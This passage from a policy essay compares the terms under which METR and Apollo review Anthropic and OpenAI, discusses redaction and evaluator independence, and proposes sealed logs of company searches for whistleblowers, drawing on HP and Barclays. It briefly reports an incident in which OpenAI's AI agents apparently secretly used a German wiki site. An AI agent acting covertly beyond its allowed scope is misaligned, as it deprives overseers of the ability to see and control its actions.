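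| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are much better suited to checking a leak investigation. METR can publish findings on the company's practices as well as its models, and employees can talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues. Thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

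Even at Anthropic, the exclusion for legally privileged material could hide a leak investigation completely. Companies often have lawyers direct such inquiries, as HP did, and then treat the file as privileged. In US law the privilege protects communications made to get legal advice but not the underlying facts, so METR could argue that it should see the list of searches even if it can't see the lawyers' memo. Nobody has publicly tested this. METR's list of its reviews up to November 5, 2026 includes reviews of risk reports, model evaluations and the monitoring of AI agents, but none of how a company investigates its staff.

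OpenAI's earlier dealings with evaluators show how much the terms of an outside review matter. For its June 2026 evaluation of the GPT-5.6 Sol model, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. After the summer pilot of the agent-monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed.

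The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was more open about redactions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But OpenAI set the terms, which limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The evaluators spent six days on site and received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit. They acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

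David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that evaluators want to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators. Anthropic compares METR with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away.

More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. These would matter most to a would-be whistleblower, though the company might still learn of the conversation from her calendar or a badge reader.

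### When the suspect appoints the checkers

Someone appointed by company leaders can still act as a check on them if the leaders can't easily remove that person. Barclays nominates its own whistleblowers' champions, the people responsible for its whistleblowing systems, but UK regulators must approve them. Under requirements the regulators published with Staley's fine, the champions had to attest personally each year that those systems were sound. The Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority imposed the fine jointly with the FCA, said Barclays also had to report any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. These requirements applied to cases until the end of 2020 and were the first of their kind.

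This is the most promising model among the cases, though it came after the event and left Staley in his job. It required someone whose career was at risk to report each search for a whistleblower in writing to a body the bank didn't control, but it didn't ban the searches.

The equivalent for an AI company would be an annual filing to a regulator that counts the company's attempts to identify people who had reported a concern. For each attempt, the filing would name whoever asked for it and state whether the report accused that person. A chief executive could omit an attempt, but the security employee who made it would then know that the company had made a false statement to a regulator, which is much easier to report than a suspicion about a secret loyalty.

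This check depends on there being an employee who knows about the investigation and can object. An HP security employee objected in writing, and a Barclays employee went to the board. If a chief executive can get a list of names by typing a question into an AI tool, no other employee has to be involved who could object or remember what happened. The only record may be the log, in a system whose administrators work for the chief executive.

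The company could send a log entry to an outside body as each search happens. The entry would need to show only who requested the search, whose records it opened and when, and the body could keep it sealed until an employee or a regulator challenged a dismissal. The chief executive could not delete the outside copy, even if he had appointed everyone else involved in the investigation. Security teams could fairly object that a list of employees under suspicion would be useful to a foreign spy. Encrypting the entries so that the body could open them only with a court's permission would reduce that risk.
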